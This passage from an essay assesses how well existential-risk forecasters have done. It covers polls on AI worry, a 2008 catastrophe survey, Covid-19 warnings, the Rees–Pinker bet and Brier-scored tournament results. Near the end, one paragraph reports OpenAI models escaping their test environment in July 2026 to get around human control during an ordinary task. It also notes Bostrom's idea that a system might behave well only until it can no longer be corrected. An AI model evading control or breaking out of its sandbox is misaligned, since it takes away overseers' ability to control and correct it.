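| November 2021 | 37% | – |
| December 2022 | 38% | Release of ChatGPT, two weeks earlier |
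| August 2023 | 52% | Spread of ChatGPT; GPT-4; pause letter; one-sentence statement |
| August 2024 | 51% | Bletchley Park summit |
| June 2025 | 50% | Much more capable models |

Nearly all the change came in eight months when a new technology and two famous warnings arrived together, so the poll cannot separate their effects. The experiments help a little. If one American in ten read something like Hoes and Gilardi's headlines and each moved by 0.25 points, the national average would rise by 0.025 points on a five-point scale, too little for an ordinary poll to detect. To produce a jump like that of 2023, a campaign would need to reach most of the country or persuade people far more effectively than those headlines did. ChatGPT did reach a very large audience, and people could try it for themselves. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) likewise suggests that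 ChatGPT increased both investment in AI and concern about extinction, so the warnings need not have caused the boom.

Concern about extinction in particular has changed little. In April 2023, 46% of Americans told the pollster YouGov that they were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race, compared with 43% in mid-2025. The Existential Risk Observatory's narrower measure, public awareness of the danger, rose from 7% to 12% between early and mid-2023.

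Politicians also learn little about people's priorities from their agreement with a statement. In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters, 70% agreed with the one-sentence statement, quoted in its exact wording. But the roughly 10,000 people in five countries whom Trippenbach's group surveyed in 2025 ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The group also found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through both open letters and the Bletchley summit. They rose only in August 2025, after news reports about teenagers who had died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots.

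### Fatalism and credibility

Some critics think that predictions of doom make people give up. Trippenbach and colleagues cite psychological research in which people reminded of death cling to their existing beliefs and avoid the subject, but their own survey did not test whether anyone had lost hope. In Johanna's experiment, people who read the frightening article were more willing to support a six-month pause, and more likely than those who read nothing to say they would look for information and discuss the danger. Research on other subjects, mostly health, has had similar results. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 127 papers on frightening messages, covering about 27,000 people. They found a modest positive effect on attitudes and behaviour, and no conditions under which such messages reliably backfired.

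Campaigners who want regulation risk persuading people that it won't work. In Johanna's data, people supported regulation more if they thought it would work, while the people in Hou's study became less confident that testing could make AI safe. Someone who concludes that no test can help may see little point in a law that requires tests, although they might support a ban.

The worry about credibility is harder to test. Johanna's readers found the frightening article less believable than the hopeful one, though it still raised their estimates of the risk most. Price describes a 2023 *Washington Post* article quoting critics who thought the claims sounded "closer to a religion than research". Price replied with the field's usual argument that even a small chance of so great a loss deserves serious study. That is a good reason to fund the research, but it does not settle how certain campaigners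 should sound. Yudkowsky and Soares chose to sound very certain. The experiments cannot show how much trust they will lose as a result, because researchers recorded people's answers within a single session and did not check whether trust lasted.

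## How the field's warnings compare with what happened

Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction if it comes true. Survival proves little, because someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in six expects to survive five times out of six. Carl Sagan observed that no experiment can test an apocalyptic prediction, "at least not more than once". *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2024) quotes him and reviews 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of hazard. It found that researchers in the field often cite weak estimates even where better ones exist.

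Forecasters usually improve by finding out how they did. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) point out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that this feedback is slow for existential risk, and that good short-term proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. But people in the field have also made claims about smaller and nearer-term events, such as disasters that kill millions or what a technology will do by a certain date, and some of those claims can now be tested.

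### The 2008 Oxford survey

The Future of Humanity Institute's conference in July 2008 covered pandemics, asteroids, gamma-ray bursts and famine, according to Reason's *The End of Humanity*, a journalist's report with a headline about nuclear weapons, nanotechnology and "God-like" AI. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave participants an informal survey asking for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) gives the medians but not the number of respondents. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, though some may have meant zero, and advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". The respondents had all chosen to attend a conference on catastrophe, which probably raised the figures.

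| Cause of death before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction | Million-death level by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% | Reached |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | Reached, if Covid-19 was natural |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | No confirmed case |
| Nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | Not reached |
| Molecular nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | Not reached |
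| Nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% | Not reached |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | Not reached |
| Biggest nanotech accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | Not reached |
| All causes | – | – | 19% | – |

About a fifth of the period has passed. If a disaster has probability *p* by 2100 and is equally likely in every year, the chance that it has happened by now is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^0.2

The median estimate of 25% for nanotech weapons implies about a 6% chance of such a disaster within the first eighteen years, so its absence is hardly evidence against the respondents. For a natural pandemic, the chance is about 17%. Leaving out wars, whose deaths add up from year to year, the seven other medians imply an average of about 0.4 disasters by now, and there has been one. That is a reasonable result, but one event is too few to distinguish good estimates from mediocre ones. The pandemic question was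 also badly worded. AIDS was already killing more than a million people a year in 2008, so respondents who said 60% must have been thinking of a new disease.

The survey's estimates of the relative risk from each hazard have held up less well than its totals. The median respondent thought weapons based on molecular nanotechnology were more than twice as likely as superintelligent AI to kill a million people by 2100. "Molecular nanotechnology" meant machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. Nobody has come close to building such machines, while AI has advanced very quickly. Nanotechnology could still catch up by 2100, but the survey gave people choosing a career in 2008 good reason to work on nanotechnology rather than AI.

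### Covid-19

Before 2020 the field's warnings about disease were mostly about engineered viruses and laboratory accidents. Beard and colleagues describe how several scientists estimated the risk from experiments that make influenza more dangerous by multiplying the chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected by the chance that the infection then spreads. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby put the annual risk at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 for each laboratory doing such work. Ron Fouchier, who had run some of the experiments, used the same general method but got a figure many orders of magnitude lower.

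The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's warnings came closer to what happened. Its 2018 study had singled out RNA viruses that spread through the air, and the Covid-19 virus is one. In October 2019, with money from Open Philanthropy, the centre ran an exercise in which a new coronavirus passed from pigs to people and killed 65 million. The organisers later said it was not a prediction. Coronaviruses were a sensible choice after the SARS outbreak of 2003, so the exercise shows that specialists understood the danger but not that they knew when it would arrive.

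The centre did worse at judging which countries were ready. In the same month, it and two partners published an index of countries' preparedness, which Open Philanthropy had also helped to fund. The United States ranked first and Britain second, but both then had higher death rates than many countries below them. The centre and its partners did warn that no country was fully prepared, but their index measured laboratories, plans and laws much better than whether leaders would use them.

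In 2019, Cassidy Nelson and colleagues at Oxford examined the British government's approach to emerging diseases and bioweapons, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Archived Papers*. The institute's biosecurity team raised the alarm early when Covid-19 appeared. The warning was useful to those who heeded it, but it came after the outbreak had begun. In 2020, Nelson and Gregory Lewis proposed a national institute for biological security. Britain replaced its public-health agency the following year and published a new biological security strategy in 2023, though the pandemic had already given ministers ample reason to act.

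The most effective preparation for Covid-19 came from outside the field. The vaccines drew on decades of mostly public research, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which governments and foundations had set up in 2017, paid for some of the early development. The field had been right to call pandemics neglected, but its work had had very little effect by the time Covid-19 arrived. The pandemic was far too mild to test the field's more distinctive claim, that an engineered disease could end civilisation.

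### The Rees–Pinker bet

Covid-19 should have made it possible to settle a prediction by Martin Rees. On the website Long Bets, he wagered that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. Steven Pinker, a Harvard cognitive scientist and author of two books on the long decline of violence, poverty and disease, accepted the bet in 2017 for $400, with the winnings going to charity.

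Rees and Pinker set out their reasons in a joint article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees 2021). Rees thought that steady progress could lull people into overconfidence, because rare extreme events make up most of the risk. He also argued that nobody can enforce rules on biotechnology worldwide, because it needs no conspicuous equipment. Pinker answered that few people want senseless destruction, and fewer still have the skill and discipline to engineer a virus. He added that pessimists have an unfair advantage in public debate, because people see them as serious and responsible and optimists as naive.

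Covid-19 caused more than a million casualties, so the bet depended on whether the virus had come from an animal or a laboratory. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts favoured an animal origin, which would have made Pinker the winner, but the two men agreed to wait for better evidence. In 2022 they adopted a rule from the forecasting website Metaculus, under which Rees would win if at least two public-health agencies from a list of eleven said before the end of 2024 that a laboratory origin was more likely than not.

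In The Spectator's *Wuhan wager*, the science writer Matt Ridley, co-author of a book on the virus's origin, complained that this rule would produce the wrong winner. The list included the World Health Organization, the Chinese agency and Public Health England, which no longer existed. Metaculus forecasters gave a 2% chance of a yes on the question that matches the bet, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim*. No agency on the list had backed a laboratory origin by December 2024, which left Pinker the winner under the rule, although he told Ridley he put the probability of a laboratory leak at 0.6. Rees also thought the odds had shifted towards a leak.

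In *Betting men*, Pinker (2024) defended the rule because a bet needs a fixed criterion and a deadline, and the original wording had been too vague to settle the bet. He agreed that winning would not resolve the scientific question. Weeks after the deadline, the CIA said with low confidence that a laboratory origin was more likely, but still called both explanations plausible (Fortune, 2025). It based this on a new analysis of old intelligence, and an intelligence agency's judgment would not have counted toward the bet anyway. The release of Anthony Fauci's pandemic diaries revived the argument in July 2026 (Carlson, 2026, *Animal spillover?*).

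The bet is therefore very weak evidence of whether Rees or Pinker understood biological risk better. They had fixed the number of casualties and the date but had no reliable way to establish the cause. A human judge can settle a bet with vague terms, though the loser may not accept the ruling. In 1995 the writer Kirkpatrick Sale bet the *Wired* editor Kevin Kelly $1,000 that civilisation would collapse by 2020, and they left the decision to the book editor they shared. Kelly wrote on his blog, The Technium, that he had expected to win easily but the result turned out to be less obvious. The editor ruled for Kelly, and Sale disputed the verdict.

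### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was a much more careful attempt to test the field's judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 people. Some were specialists in AI, biology, nuclear weapons, climate or existential risk generally. The others were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of forecasting questions that resolve within about two years. Superforecasters make up roughly 1.5% of the volunteers who enter forecasting contests, according to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024).

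Participants first made their own forecasts, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and specialists. The organisers next merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists, and everyone could argue and revise their forecasts again. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that people typically spent dozens of hours on the exercise. The organisers paid for persuasive explanations as well as accuracy. Because forecasts running to 2100 could not be scored in time to pay participants, they also rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say.

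The median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 20% and 9%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Few participants changed their minds during four months of paid argument.

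Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, especially on questions so distant that nobody could prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long run. Several participants who commented on the results gave more ordinary reasons: the work was tiring, replies could take more than a week, and they knew most of their teammates only by anonymous usernames.

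The specialists were not a representative sample of their professions. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The wording of a question can matter even more than who answers it. In a separate survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people gave odds such as "1 in 1,000" than when they gave percentages, as the tournament required. An employee of the institute thought the format would affect people familiar with probabilities less, but nobody had tested how much less.

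### Scoring the Olympiad question

By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. One of these questions was when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%.

Forecasting contests usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome. Let *p* be the forecast probability, and let *o* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

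Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25. On the Olympiad question the scores are:

Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.955

Specialists: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.835

Both groups did very badly, though the specialists did slightly better. The Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual result on three standard tests of language models, so the same calculation can be done for those.

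| Question | Superforecasters | Brier score | Specialists | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 0.955 | 8.6% | 0.835 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 0.823 | 21.4% | 0.618 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 0.861 | 25.0% | 0.563 |
| QuALITY (long reading passages) | 20.1% | 0.638 | 43.5% | 0.319 |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **0.819** | **24.6%** | **0.584** |

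Based on the Olympiad result, someone who had trusted both groups equally should now favour the specialists by 8.6 to 2.3, or nearly four to one. The other three results also support the specialists, but they are not independent evidence, because all four came from language models improving much faster than nearly anyone expected.

Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen. Both groups expected too much of green technology, and the specialists expected more. The specialists predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million.

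The organisers had hoped to learn whose long-run forecasts deserved more trust. They found no link between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about existential risk, so the disagreement between the 1% and 6% forecasts remains. Brier scores can't settle it either, because people can record them only if humanity survives, and in that case the lowest forecast always scores best. If humanity reaches 2100, the 1% forecast will score 0.0001 and the 6% forecast 0.0036, where lower is better. If humanity dies out, the scores would be 0.980 and 0.884.

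### FTX

The field did not foresee the collapse of its second-largest donor. In 2022 many organisations in the field made plans that depended on Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. Few outsiders could have known that he was using customers' money, but they could have seen a risk without suspecting fraud. Tyler Moore and Nicolas Christin had reported in 2013 that 18 of the 40 Bitcoin exchanges they studied had already closed. A grantee who took that rate seriously would have avoided hiring people before the money to pay them arrived.

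*Time* magazine reported in 2023 that former colleagues of Bankman-Fried had warned leading effective altruists about his conduct several years before the collapse. Misjudging one businessman counts against the idea that people who study catastrophes for a living are good at noticing those nearest to them, but it does not mean they are wrong about viruses or AI.

### Remembered hits and prevented disasters

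Any list of past warnings is a biased sample. If people issue a hundred separate warnings and each has a 5% chance of coming true, about five will, even if nobody has special insight. Journalists then interview those five forecasters. Ridley called Covid-19 exactly what Rees had predicted, but few people remember the survey respondents who expected nanotech weapons. Critics, in turn, tend to remember the famines Paul Ehrlich predicted and the metals wager he lost better than warnings that came true. The 2008 survey and the tournament are more useful than either kind of list because their organisers recorded every forecast before anyone knew the outcomes.

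A warning can also turn out wrong because people acted on it. Beard and colleagues note that taking a threat more seriously may lead to greater efforts against it, so estimates that assume present policies will generally overstate the danger. Pinker listed the "Y2K bug", the fear that computers would fail at the start of the year 2000, among doomsday predictions that proved false. Programmers had spent years repairing the software, but several countries that did much less also had little trouble, so the repairs don't fully explain why so little went wrong.

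The evidence of prevention is stronger for the ozone layer. Chemists warned in 1974 that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would damage it. Scientists measured the damage in the 1980s, governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out, and the amount of them in the air later fell. Each of these steps is documented, but no comparable record supports the claim that warnings prevented a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Without such a record, forecasters can say that any disaster that didn't happen would have happened without their warning, and then no outcome can count against the forecast.

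### Claims about AI from before 2015

In the abstract of his 2002 paper, Bostrom named nanotechnology and machine intelligence as the technologies most likely to transform humanity's prospects. By late 2026 he had been proved right about machine intelligence, but there was little evidence to support his claim about nanotechnology. His record was still better than most people's, since few academics in 2002 thought AI was worth worrying about.

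AI forecasts from the early 2010s often gave dates that were too late. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote that Go programs might beat the world champion in about a decade if they kept improving at their recent rate. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than two years later. Participants at the Oxford institute's 2011 conference on AI gave a median date of 2050 for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence. That date is still in the future, but many researchers now expect such systems much sooner.

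In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, working in an Oxford programme connected with Bostrom's institute, estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Far fewer jobs than that have disappeared. Sandberg calls the figure widely misunderstood, and it did describe which jobs machines might become able to do, not how many workers employers would dismiss. Read that way, the estimate is much harder to disprove but less useful to anyone planning for unemployment.

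Early researchers did poorly at predicting how people would build AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute spent years on the mathematics of machines that reason from explicit goals, while companies built the leading systems by training neural networks on enormous amounts of text. Much of the institute's technical work therefore had little bearing on those systems.

Bostrom's argument about behaviour has held up better. The OpenAI models that broke out of their test environment in July 2026 acted much as he had expected, because getting around human control helped them with an ordinary task. The episode does not test his more alarming claim, that a system might behave well only until nobody could correct it.

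His claim that AI might surpass humanity within days or months is still open. So far, several rival companies have advanced at roughly the same time, which is closer to what his critics expected. But the claim applies to what happens after AI can do a researcher's whole job, so the years up to 2026 are only a partial test. A related question in the tournament is whether Bostrom will have said by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%.
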